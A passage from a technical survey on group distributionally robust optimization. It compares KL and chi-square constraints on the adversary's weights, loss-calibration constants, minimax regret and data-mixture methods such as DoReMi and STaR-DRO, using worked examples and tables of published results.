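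If training halves all the differences between the losses, a penalty with a fixed coefficient brings the weights closer to the reference weights. A divergence ball with a fixed radius does not change them, because the penalty coefficient that would give the same weights also halves. The weights therefore stay on the boundary of the ball however small the differences become.

A divergence ball can bring back the jumps in the adversary's best reply that a penalty removes. With two groups, any ball is an interval of weights, and the best reply jumps from one end to the other when the groups' losses cross. A penalty prevents this by making the adversary's payoff strictly concave, so that the best reply is unique and continuous. The payoff inside a ball is still linear, so the best reply is neither unique nor continuous when all the losses tie.

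Both forms of KL constraint discourage zero weights. As a group's weight approaches zero, the slope of the KL divergence becomes infinite, so restoring a little weight to that group lowers the divergence enough to more than make up for the lost payoff. With a single worst group $g$, all the weights in the best reply stay positive until the ball is wide enough to contain that group's vertex. The divergence at the vertex is $\log(1/p_g)$, which is 1.10 for three equal groups and about 4.45 for the waterbirds on land.

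A positive weight can still be negligible. If two groups have equal reference weights and their losses differ by $10\tau$, the group with the higher loss has about 22,000 times as much weight as the other.

### The chi-square ball and the variance of the losses

The chi-square divergence adds up squared deviations of the weight ratios from one:

$$\chi^2(q,p)=\sum_gp_g\Bigl(\frac{q_g}{p_g}-1\Bigr)^2.$$

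Let $\bar L$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group losses under the reference weights, and let $r_g=q_g/p_g-1$. Because $\sum_gp_gr_g=0$,

$$\sum_gq_gL_g=\bar L+\sum_gp_gr_g(L_g-\bar L)\le\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$$

for all weights in a ball of radius $\rho$. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal when $r_g$ is proportional to $L_g-\bar L$ and the weights use the whole radius. This gives

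$$q_g=p_g\Bigl(1+\sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{L_g-\bar L}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) proves both formulas for uniform reference weights and credits a 2020 paper by Xie and colleagues for the link to variance. Max-min training over the ball is then the same as minimizing the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation across groups.

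The weights now rise linearly with the loss, whereas under a KL constraint they rise exponentially. The derivation doesn't require the weights to be nonnegative, however, and for a large radius the formula can give a low-loss group a negative weight. Among $m$ equal groups, no loss can lie more than $\sqrt{m-1}$ standard deviations below the mean, and this extreme occurs when one group does well and all the others tie. The weights are thus sure to be nonnegative only if

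$$\rho\le\frac{1}{m-1}.$$

The limit is 0.5 for three groups and about 0.11 for ten. The ball of this radius is the largest that fits inside the simplex. For three groups, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle of weights.

For a larger radius, the adversary's best nonnegative weights are proportional to $p_g(L_g-\eta)_+$, where $\eta$ is a threshold loss. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) finds the threshold by bisection, adjusting it until the divergence equals the radius. Setting the negative weight to zero and rescaling the others is not enough, because this leaves part of the divergence budget unused.

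The best replies to the three losses, with uniform reference weights, are as follows:

| Constraint | Weight on loss 1.0 | Weight on loss 0.9 | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.100 | 0.880 |
| Chi-square ball, $\rho=0.3$ | 0.487 | 0.436 | 0.077 | 0.895 |
| Chi-square ball, $\rho=0.6$, negative weights allowed | 0.551 | 0.478 | −0.029 | 0.976 |
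| Chi-square ball, $\rho=0.6$, nonnegative weights | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.963 |

If the best-served group has a negative weight, the learner can lower the objective by doing worse on that group. In the third row, if that group's loss rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the objective would fall from 0.976 to 0.973.

A chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ around the data shares also guarantees a minimum effective sample size. Expanding the square gives $\sum_gq_g^2/p_g=1+\chi^2(q,p)$, so with $n$ training examples the effective sample size is at least $n/(1+\rho)$. On Waterbirds, a radius of 9 guarantees about 480 images, the same as a cap of 10. The vertex that puts all the weight on a small group is much farther away under chi-square divergence. Its distance is $1/p_g-1$, or about 85 for waterbirds on land.

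### Two groups leave only one path

With $c=1.5$ in the running example, a cap of 2.5 and a floor of 0.625 both gave B a weight of 0.5. A KL penalty can give the same solution. At $\theta=0.5$, B's loss exceeds A's by 1.5, and equal weights require

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}+\frac{1.5}{\tau}=0,$$

so $\tau=1.5/\log4\approx1.08$. The chi-square divergence of a weight $w$ on B from the training shares is $(w-0.2)^2/0.16$, so a radius of 0.5625 also allows a weight of up to 0.5. A KL ball does the same with a radius of about 0.223.

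Two weights that sum to one depend on a single number, $w$. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the learner's best model moves along a path from the best model for A to the best model for B. Every constraint selects a point on this path, so tuning the strength of one constraint can reproduce the solution of any other, as long as its strength can vary over the same range.

The match holds only for the problem the designer tuned the constraints on. If $c$ falls to 0.2 and the settings stay the same, the cap, the floor and both balls still give B a weight of 0.5, because B's loss is still higher at that weight. Under the KL penalty, B's weight depends on the difference between the losses, which is now smaller, so the weight falls to about 0.30. B's loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.45 under the other constraints.

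With three groups, the adversary must also divide the remaining weight between the other two. In the three-group example, when the worst group has a weight of about one half, the cap gives all the rest to the second group, a floor of 0.75 divides it equally, and the KL and chi-square constraints fall in between. If each group's loss is the squared distance of the model from that group's ideal, the best model is the weighted average of the three ideals. The possible models fill a triangle (unless the ideals lie on a line), and each kind of constraint traces a different curve through it as its strength varies. Experiments with three or more groups therefore test a constraint's shape better than experiments with two.

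### Smaller gaps with negative weights

Jung and colleagues use the chi-square ball to reduce differences in accuracy between groups, which is not quite the goal of max-min training. Their method, FairDRO, applies a separate adversary to each class of labels, so that, for example, it compares error rates for men and women among people with high incomes and again among people with low incomes. Within a class, the largest gap $\Delta$ between two groups' error rates satisfies

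$$\sqrt2\,\sigma\le\Delta\le m\sqrt2\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error rates. Penalizing this deviation therefore also controls the gap, though only loosely when there are many groups.

Their comparison of allowed sets covers four datasets. Adult (income prediction) and COMPAS (reoffending) have two groups each, UTKFace (age from photographs) has four and CivilComments (toxic comments) has five. For each method, Jung and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Both ordinary training and the accuracy measure gave all combinations of class and group equal weight. Each cell below gives the average gap over the classes in percentage points, followed by worst-group accuracy in percent:

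| Allowed weights within each class | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 6.8 / 76.9 | 14.5 / 50.8 | 19.4 / 61.0 | 12.2 / 61.3 |
| Full simplex | 5.9 / 77.7 | 6.4 / 53.6 | 14.5 / 63.8 | 9.2 / 71.5 |
| Chi-square ball, nonnegative | 5.8 / 77.4 | 6.4 / 53.9 | 13.8 / 66.5 | 7.9 / 67.2 |
| Chi-square ball, negative allowed | 2.0 / 75.6 | 5.2 / 53.9 | 14.3 / 65.8 | 7.1 / 62.9 |

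Replacing the simplex with a nonnegative ball made almost no difference on the two datasets with two groups, where the ball is only an interval of weights. It had a larger effect with four or five groups, raising worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points on UTKFace and lowering it by 4.3 points on CivilComments.

Allowing negative weights reduced the gap on three of the four datasets but did not improve worst-group accuracy on any of them. On Adult, the gap shrank by 3.8 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 1.8 points, to below that of ordinary training. Some of the reduction in the gap therefore came from lower accuracy for the better-served groups. Jung and colleagues present the negative weights as a way to penalize those groups more strongly, which suits a designer who values equal accuracy for its own sake but is a poor choice for protecting the worst-off group. Plain group DRO over all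 combinations of class and group had the highest worst-group accuracy on Adult (78.6%) and COMPAS (57.6%).

The group weights also jumped in the experiments, as a ball allows them to. With two groups and uniform reference weights, the formula gives weights of $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac12\sqrt\rho$ however small the difference in loss, and the weights swap when the losses cross. On COMPAS, the weights oscillated as the group losses fluctuated. FairDRO therefore averages the newly computed weights with the previous ones, and gives the new weights less influence as training proceeds. On Adult, this smoothing reduced the gap from 5.8 to 2.0 points, about as much as the negative weights did.

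In principle, the variance formula makes the adversary unnecessary, since the learner could penalize the spread of the losses directly. Jung and colleagues tried penalizing the variance of the groups' cross-entropy losses, because error rates have no useful gradient. The gap was larger than with FairDRO on Adult and COMPAS but smaller on UTKFace (12.3 points, compared with 14.3 for FairDRO), and training failed on CivilComments. FairDRO doesn't need a gradient for the error rates because it uses them only to set the weights and updates the model with cross-entropy.

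### Translation between many languages

Zhou and colleagues apply a nonnegative chi-square ball to translation systems that handle several languages with one model, treating each language pair as a group. They argue that group DRO ignores too much. Suppose that one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs and another has a loss of 1.0 on all three. Group DRO prefers the second model, though most people would choose the first. With uniform reference weights and a chi-square radius of 0.2, the first model's worst-case loss is 0.64, so it wins easily. It remains the better choice up to a radius of about 1.44, where the adversary can put 90% of its weight on the third pair. (Zhou and colleagues define the divergence with a factor of one half, so the radii here are twice theirs.)

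Their main experiment used about five million sentence pairs, each matching an English sentence with one in German (50%), French (36%), Tamil (10%) or Turkish (4%). They set the radius of the ball around these shares to 0.6. This lets the adversary raise Turkish to about 19% of the training data, nearly five times its share, while keeping the effective sample above 62% of the data.

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of updating the weights. Primal-dual training takes a small gradient step on both the model and the weights after every batch, and multiplies each example's gradient according to its group's weight. They found that this worked poorly with Transformers, the usual neural networks for translation, because the multipliers act like changes in the learning rate, to which Transformers are very sensitive. Their alternative, iterated best response, computes the adversary's best weights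 once per epoch from running averages of the losses. It then samples the epoch's training sentences according to those weights and trains on them in the ordinary way. Under group DRO, this method would spend a whole epoch on one language.

The results below are average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, so higher is better. The cap is the CVaR constraint of Oren and colleagues, and its step-by-step version sets the weights with the greedy rule.

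| Constraint on the weights | Weight updates | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the data shares (ERM) | None | 23.99 | 19.87 |
| Fixed, proportional to the fifth root of data size | None | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Full simplex (group DRO) | Every step | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| Cap | Every step | 23.97 | 19.82 |
| Cap | Every epoch | 24.52 | 19.82 |
| Chi-square ball | Every step | 24.57 | 19.99 |
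| Chi-square ball | Every epoch | 25.06 | 20.72 |

Using the ball and updating once per epoch helped by similar amounts. With updates every epoch, replacing the cap with the ball added 0.54 points for translation into English and 0.90 for translation from English. With the ball, replacing step-by-step updates with one per epoch added 0.49 and 0.73 points. Among the robust methods, only the ball with updates every epoch beat sampling in proportion to the fifth root of data size, a common heuristic that uses fixed weights and no adversary. Its lead was just 0.30 and 0.43 points.

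In translation into English, limiting the weights prevented most of the drop in German scores that occurred under group DRO. Group DRO raised Turkish from 19.85 under ERM to 21.89 but lowered German from 29.98 to 26.72. The best chi-square method raised Turkish to 22.33 and lowered German only to 29.67. French and Tamil improved as well.

An adaptive method can also respond to difficulty that can't be predicted from data size. In a second experiment, on translations of TED talks, the adversary kept extra weight on Korean throughout training. Korean had one of the largest datasets, with about 206,000 sentences, but its loss stayed high, perhaps because it differs so much from English. Hindi had only about 19,000 sentences and received extra weight early on, but not after its loss had fallen. A fixed rule based on data size would have kept extra weight on Hindi and given little to Korean.

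The results are hard to attribute to the ball alone, because the best chi-square method used a different learning-rate schedule from ordinary training, and all the robust methods subtracted a baseline from each group's loss before setting the weights.

### Sparse weights and STaR-DRO

The KL and chi-square penalties belong to one family. For uniform reference weights, the adversary can pay

$$\frac{\tau}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_gq_g^\alpha,$$

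where $\alpha>1$. This is a Tsallis penalty, after the physicist who generalized entropy in this way. At $\alpha=2$, it is a multiple of the chi-square divergence plus a constant, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the reply approaches that of a KL penalty. For any $\alpha$ above 1, the slope of the penalty stays finite as a weight approaches zero, so the best reply can give a group a weight of exactly zero.

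Fodeh and colleagues use this geometry in STaR-DRO, their 2026 method for fine-tuning language models. They smooth each group's loss over time and divide it by the average to get a relative loss $a_g$. The weights then change according to

$$q_g^{t+1}=\Bigl[(q_g^t)^{\alpha-1}+(\alpha-1)\eta a_g-\lambda\Bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ makes the weights sum to one. A group whose bracket is negative gets no weight. Fodeh and colleagues argue that the ordinary group DRO update, which always leaves every group some weight, dilutes the training signal for the groups that need it.

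Like the group DRO update, this one limits only how fast the weights move. Suppose the three example groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, with $\alpha=1.3$ and a step size of 0.003, the largest values in their experiments. The third group's weight would reach zero after about 840 updates, whereas the exponential update of group DRO would leave it at about 0.03 by then. The second group's weight would reach zero after about 7,800 updates, even though its loss is only 0.1 below the highest.

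STaR-DRO therefore depends on other safeguards, including the multipliers that keep every group at normal strength or above. Fodeh and colleagues also use the robust weighting only in the last two of three training epochs. With a maximum multiplier of 15, a group with a quarter of the adversary's weight among nine groups trains at about 4.5 times normal strength.

They varied $\alpha$, the step size and the smoothing to find suitable settings, and used the entropy $-\sum_gq_g\log q_g$ to measure how evenly the adversary spread its weight. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of groups, which is nine when nine groups have equal weights. The aggressive settings, which put nearly all the weight on two groups, had at most 2.7 effective groups. Weak or late reweighting left the weights almost uniform, so training was close to ordinary fine-tuning. They recommend settings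 between these extremes.

Their test task is to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine communication codes and 38 more specific sub-codes, and to mark the supporting text. The nine codes are the groups. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for codes and then sub-codes:

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |
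| 8 billion | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
| 1 billion | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |

Group DRO lowered both scores on the three smaller models, by an average of 1.91 points for codes and 1.64 for sub-codes. STaR-DRO improved on ordinary fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the smallest model's code score fell by 0.08 points, although Fodeh and colleagues claim an improvement for all four models.

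On the 3-billion-parameter model, group DRO lowered the average validation loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, but its F1 scores fell. The loss covers every token of the output, including punctuation and formatting, while F1 depends only on the final labels. A method can therefore lower the groups' losses without improving the decisions that matter to users.

Fodeh and colleagues then removed parts of STaR-DRO from the same model. The full method raised the code score by 1.13 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fell to 0.07 points without loss smoothing and to 0.27 without dividing by the average loss. Without the bounded multipliers, the score was 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning. None of these variants replaced the sparse Tsallis update with the exponential one, so the benefit of exact zeros is unproven. All the results come from one clinical dataset, with 1,268 training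 sentences from a single health system.

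## Can correcting the losses replace a constraint on the weights?

Correcting the losses can replace a constraint if the weights concentrate because one group has a higher unavoidable loss than the others. The adversary gives more weight to groups with higher losses, even when no model could reduce those losses. Caps, floors and penalties limit how much the weights concentrate but leave the losses uncorrected. Subtracting the unavoidable part of each group's loss removes this cause of concentration, but it does not prevent oscillation or make up for a shortage of data.

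### Subtracting a constant from each group's loss

A correction gives each group $g$ a constant $r_g$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_gq_g\bigl(L_g(\theta)-r_g\bigr).$$

For fixed weights, the constants do not affect which model is best, so they influence the solution only through the adversary's choice. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Słowik and Bottou call them calibration constants and suggest setting each one to the lowest loss attainable on that group alone:

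$$r_g=\min_\theta L_g(\theta).$$

In the running example with $c=1.5$, these constants are 0 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The corrected losses are $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, so the saddle point is $\theta=0.5$ with a weight of 0.5 on each group. Each group's loss is then 0.25 above its own optimum. The cap of 2.5 gave the same model, but the designer had to choose that cap. The corrected solution also does not depend on $c$ or on the groups' shares of the data.

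With these constants, group $k$ has an excess loss of zero at its own best model, so it can hold all the weight only if every other group also has an excess loss of zero there. That happens only when a single model is optimal for all the groups.

The correction would also have helped in the experiment by Piratla and colleagues in which a fifth of one group's labels were wrong. If the model cannot tell the groups apart and gives the correct label probability $p$, the excess loss is $-\ln p$ on clean data and $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{p}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1-p}$ on noisy data. The two are equal at $p\approx0.92$, where the noisy group has a weight of about 0.38 instead of 1.

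Correcting the losses leaves several problems unsolved. The corrected payoff is still linear in the weights, so full best responses still make the model in the running example alternate between 0 and 1. A group can also still get no weight. In Thudi and Maddison's three-group regression example, every group's lowest attainable loss is zero, so the correction changes nothing and the middle group gets no weight. Unlike a cap, the correction also doesn't limit a small group's weight in proportion to its data.

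### Any mixture is robust for some constants

The choice of constants can determine the solution as completely as the choice of weights. If we subtract $r$ from B's loss and nothing from A's, the saddle-point weight on B is

$$w=\frac{1+c-r}{2},$$

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With $c=1.5$, different constants give the following solutions:

| Constant $r$ | Weight on B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Equivalent method |
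|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Group DRO |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.56 | |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | Equal excess losses |
| 2.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.14 | ERM |

Słowik and Bottou prove the general result, a converse to their theorem that some mixture of the group losses has zero gradient at a robust solution. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the mixture loss $\sum_g\lambda_gL_g(\theta)$, with nonnegative weights $\lambda_g$ that sum to one. Then $\theta^*$ is also a local minimum of the corrected robust problem with constants $r_g=L_g(\theta^*)$.

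The proof is short. With these constants, every corrected loss is zero at $\theta^*$, and so is their maximum. If $\theta^*$ were not a local minimum of the corrected problem, there would be models arbitrarily close to it with

$$\max_g\bigl(L_g(\theta)-L_g(\theta^*)\bigr)<0.$$

Such a model would have a lower loss than $\theta^*$ on every group, and so a lower mixture loss, which contradicts the assumption that $\theta^*$ was a local minimum of the mixture loss. The argument does not require convex losses.

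Since the data shares are one possible set of weights, every ERM solution is a robust solution for some constants. Calling a model "robust" is therefore uninformative unless we know the constants, and leaving them out is the same as choosing equal ones. Słowik and Bottou conclude that specifying the constants means deciding which differences in performance between groups are acceptable. They think constants may be easier to choose than weights because constants have natural reference points. Equal constants protect the worst-off group, while constants set to each group's optimal loss favor a model that does almost as well on every group as a model dedicated to that group.

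Słowik and Bottou also mention a choice for regression, due to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, which sets $r_g$ to the variance of the outcomes in the group. Subtracting this variance from the squared error gives the negative of the variance the model explains, so the learner maximizes the smallest explained variance across groups. This takes less computation because it requires no separate models, but it treats all variation in the outcomes as part of the baseline, even when the inputs could predict much of it.

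### Minimax regret

Subtracting each group's own optimum is a form of minimax regret, a rule that compares a model with the best one for the circumstances that actually arise. The regret of a model $\theta$ under the weights $q$ is its weighted loss minus the lowest loss attainable on that mixture:

$$F(\theta,q)-H(q).$$

The first term is linear in $q$ and $H$ is concave, so the regret is convex in $q$. A convex function on the simplex reaches its maximum at a vertex, where the regret is one group's loss minus that group's optimal loss. Minimizing the worst regret over the full simplex is therefore the same as subtracting each group's optimal loss from its loss and minimizing the largest difference.

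The two methods differ when the adversary's allowed set is smaller. In the running example, the regret is $(\theta-w)^2$, where $w$ is the weight on B. A cap of 2.5 allows any $w$ from 0 to 0.5, so the model with the lowest worst regret is $\theta=0.25$. Under the same cap, subtracting the groups' own optima still gives $\theta=0.5$. The answers differ because regret compares the model with the best one for each allowed mixture, while the correction uses the best one for each group, even though the cap rules out a population made up only of B.

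Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* how worst-case loss can favor a poor model when one distribution is noisy. A learner has to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution, and its loss is the squared error. The first distribution always gives 0.1, while the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a mean of 0.5. The learner can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. An estimate of 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while an estimate of 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Noise contributes 0.25 to the loss on the second distribution whichever estimate the learner chooses. Worst-case loss selects 0.6 because 0.26 is less than 0.29, but the worst regret for 0.6 is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for 0.3.

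They also prove that the worst regret of a model trained on $n$ examples exceeds the best attainable value by at most order $B/\sqrt n$, if no test distribution makes any example more than $B$ times as likely as in training. For squared error and a convex class of models, the excess shrinks faster, in proportion to $B/n$. They show that the worst-case loss of a model trained by distributionally robust optimization cannot, in general, approach its optimum faster than $1/\sqrt n$. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops algorithms that minimize the worst excess loss using small random samples.

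Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which worst-case loss arguably makes the better choice. Three models have the following losses, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\varepsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\varepsilon$ |

Minimax regret selects $f_2$, although $f_3$ is almost as good on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2. This happens because $f_1$, which neither rule would choose, sets the baseline of zero for distribution 1. Without $f_1$, the worst regret would be 0.5 for $f_2$ and only $\varepsilon$ for $f_3$, so minimax regret would select $f_3$. The result can thus depend on a model that nobody would deploy. In practice, a larger network may fit one group extremely well on its own and so change that group's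 baseline.

### Evidence from language models and photographs

Oren and colleagues tested what happens without a correction in their work on topic CVaR. Their loss for a sentence $x$ on topic $z$ is

$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p(x\mid z)$ is the sentence's true probability within its topic. Averaged over a topic, this is the KL divergence between the topic's distribution and the model. The average of the first term is the negative of the topic's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. In ordinary training, this term is a constant and can be left out. In max-min training, it differs between topics and so affects the adversary's choice.

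In a simplified version of their toy example, a review is one of two equally likely sentences and a news item is one of four. A language model has to divide its probability between the two topics. Without the correction, the losses are equal when news gets two thirds of the probability and reviews get one third, because news has more sentences to cover. With the correction, they are equal when each topic gets half.

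Without correction, a topic's weight grows exponentially with its unavoidable loss, as in the gated language models of Cortes and colleagues. If the topics share no sentences, a topic with 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) more entropy per sentence than another gets about 150 times its weight.

Oren and colleagues do not know the true entropies, so they estimate each topic's entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. These estimates need to be right only up to a constant shared by all topics. When they trained without subtracting this baseline from the losses, training concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which has higher entropy than the reviews, and the model did poorly on reviews. The model did not fail completely, but it became less robust as the share of reviews in the training data fell.

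The cap could not have prevented this, because when news made up 90% of the text, a cap of 5 allowed news topics to take all the weight except the small minimum reserved for the others. The experiment therefore shows that a cap may not be enough when the harder group is also the larger one. Whether the correction would have been enough alone remains untested, since every version with a baseline also had a cap and a floor.

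Sagawa and colleagues use a correction that increases the adversary's attention to some groups. A small group often has a larger gap between its training loss and its loss on new data, because a network can memorize its few examples. On Waterbirds, even with a strong penalty on large parameters, the gap between training and test accuracy under group DRO was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They therefore solve

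$$\min_\theta\max_g\Bigl\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Bigr\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. In the notation above, $r_g=-C/\sqrt{n_g}$. With $C=2$, the adjustment adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500 images. The learner has to reduce the small group's training loss further to compensate.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and average accuracy barely changed. Of the values of $C$ that Sagawa and colleagues tried on Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. At $C=4$, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

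### DoReMi and the choice of pretraining data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, apply the idea of excess loss to the mixture of texts used to train large language models. Their groups are domains of text such as Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using its loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
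3. Average the adversary's weights over all the training steps, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn with those weights.

The algorithm sets each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, because the group DRO optimizer requires nonnegative losses. After each update, it also mixes the weights with uniform ones:

$$q\leftarrow(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon u,\qquad\varepsilon=0.001,$$

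where $u$ gives all domains equal weight. This is a floor relative to uniform weights. With 22 domains, no weight can fall below about 0.000045. The floor keeps a domain from becoming too light to recover, but it probably has little direct effect on the final mixture, where the smallest weight was 0.0018.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, using proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters and a main model with 8 billion. The weight on Pile-CC, a varied set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while the weight on arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The main model had lower perplexity on every domain than a model trained on the default mixture, and its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8%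 as much compute as training the main model.

They also ran the method with only the proxy's loss, which favors hard domains, and with only the negative of the reference model's loss, which favors easy ones. Neither version was as accurate as the one that used the excess loss, which is the difference between the two losses. This supports using excess loss, but the comparison measured average accuracy on later tasks rather than worst-group protection.

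The baseline in DoReMi is a single reference model rather than the best model for each domain. By the converse theorem, if the reference model minimizes the loss on its own mixture, then subtracting its losses makes that model a solution of the robust problem, with the reference weights as saddle-point weights. An exact solver could therefore return the default mixture unchanged.

The useful new weights must then come from the course of training. The proxy starts untrained, so a domain's excess loss early on partly reflects how much the proxy still has to learn about it, and the average includes those early steps. This interpretation fits two findings by Xie and colleagues. The weights vary most at the beginning of training, and a proxy with 1 billion parameters performed worse than ordinary training on all 22 domains, yet its weights still improved the large model. Those weights favored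 a different web collection, OpenWebText, and Xie and colleagues take this difference as a sign of multiple local minima.

DoReMi has had mixed results in later comparisons. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing ways of choosing a mixture in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* and found that simple rules based on each source's token count did better than manual or learned mixtures. They tested three versions of DoReMi, which apparently differ in their reference weights. At the largest training budget, the average loss per token on mathematics problems was 1.46 with the mixture from the OLMo language models as the reference, 1.47 with proportional weights and 2.42 with uniform weights. These runs simulated a limited supply of data, so the uniform version may have done badly partly because it repeated small sources too often.

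*Chameleon* (2025) reports that the weights from DoReMi and a related method, DoGE, either change with the length of proxy training or converge slowly. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports oscillating weights and says that DoReMi used over 87 times as much compute as its own method. It also criticizes the heavy weight on Pile-CC. Both papers propose competing methods.

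Other researchers drop the adversary and predict the effect of a mixture directly. *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits functions that predict a language model's performance from the proportions of its training data. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) searches for a good mixture in several rounds, using validation data from chosen tasks as the target. These methods don't need a baseline, but the designer has to choose which performance to optimize, and they protect the worst domain only if protecting it is part of that target.

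DoReMi has nevertheless remained competitive in some tests. In three sets of benchmark results in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), it averaged 41.7, 41.6 and 35.4, while data mixing laws averaged 40.6, 41.6 and 34.5.

### Errors in the baseline

The correction depends on how accurately its constants are estimated. In the running example, overestimating B's unavoidable loss by 0.6 gives $r=2.1$, which returns the ERM solution and removes all of B's extra protection. Underestimating it by 1 gives $r=0.5$, which puts all the weight back on B.

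The difficulty of a small group is especially easy to overestimate. A model trained only on 56 photographs will probably do badly on new ones, so its test loss overstates how hard the group is. Subtracting that loss would make the adversary give too little weight to a group whose main problem is a shortage of data. Training loss understates the difficulty, because a large network can fit each group almost perfectly. All the constants are then close to zero, which leaves plain group DRO.

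Even an accurate constant depends on the type of model and the data. A speech recognizer may have a high minimum loss on an accent because its design discards the relevant sounds, or because the recordings are poor. The correction treats that loss as unavoidable, although a better model or better recording equipment could reduce it. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first finding the best attainable performance on each group and deciding whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they advise investigating the data or the model before any robust training, since no choice of weights can improve on a group's own optimum.

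### Equal regret can leave a group badly off

Subtracting each group's optimum protects groups from the extra loss caused by sharing a model, but it can leave the group with the highest loss worse off. In the running example with $c=1.5$, the correction lowers A's loss from 1 to 0.25 and raises B's from 1.5 to 1.75, even though B was already worse off. Someone who accepts the difference principle could reasonably reject this trade, because B's loss is no easier to bear when much of it is unavoidable.

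The case for regret is stronger when the recorded loss is a poor measure of harm. For example, if news text has a higher loss than reviews only because its entropy is higher, its readers are not worse off. But if the loss measures missed diagnoses or wrongful refusals of credit, its absolute level matters, and subtracting a baseline removes part of the harm from the adversary's objective.

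## What robustness is given up, and what accuracy is gained?

Limiting the group weights weakens but does not remove the guarantee that max-min training gives to small groups. In exchange, the average loss falls and the model depends less on a handful of examples.

### The guarantee for groups outside the allowed set

If group DRO ends with a worst-case loss of $V$, no group has a loss above $V$. A constrained solution with the value $V$ guarantees an average loss of at most $V$ only for the group mixes in its allowed set, which usually excludes a population made up of one small group. A weaker bound still holds for that group's loss, because the adversary could have given the group some of the weight.

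Take a cap with parameter $\alpha$ and a group whose share $p_g$ is below $\alpha$. The adversary may give this group a weight of $p_g/\alpha$. If no loss is negative, the other groups cannot lower the total, so

$$V\ge\frac{p_g}{\alpha}L_g,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad L_g\le\frac{\alpha V}{p_g}.$$

In the running example with $c=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.4$, groups A and B each have a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 0.25 and 1.75, so $V=1.0$. The bound on B's loss is $0.4\cdot1.0/0.2=2.0$, which exceeds the actual loss of 1.75 only because it is computed with A's loss set to zero. Any group with a share of at least $\alpha$ can hold all the weight, so its loss cannot exceed $V$.

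The bound requires nonnegative losses, but a group's corrected loss can be negative if its baseline is too high. The negative loss can then offset a high loss in another group, and the bound fails.

A KL penalty needs no such condition. Its objective is a log-sum-exp function, and dropping all but one term of the sum gives

$$V=\tau\log\sum_hp_he^{L_h/\tau}\ge L_g-\tau\log\frac1{p_g},$$

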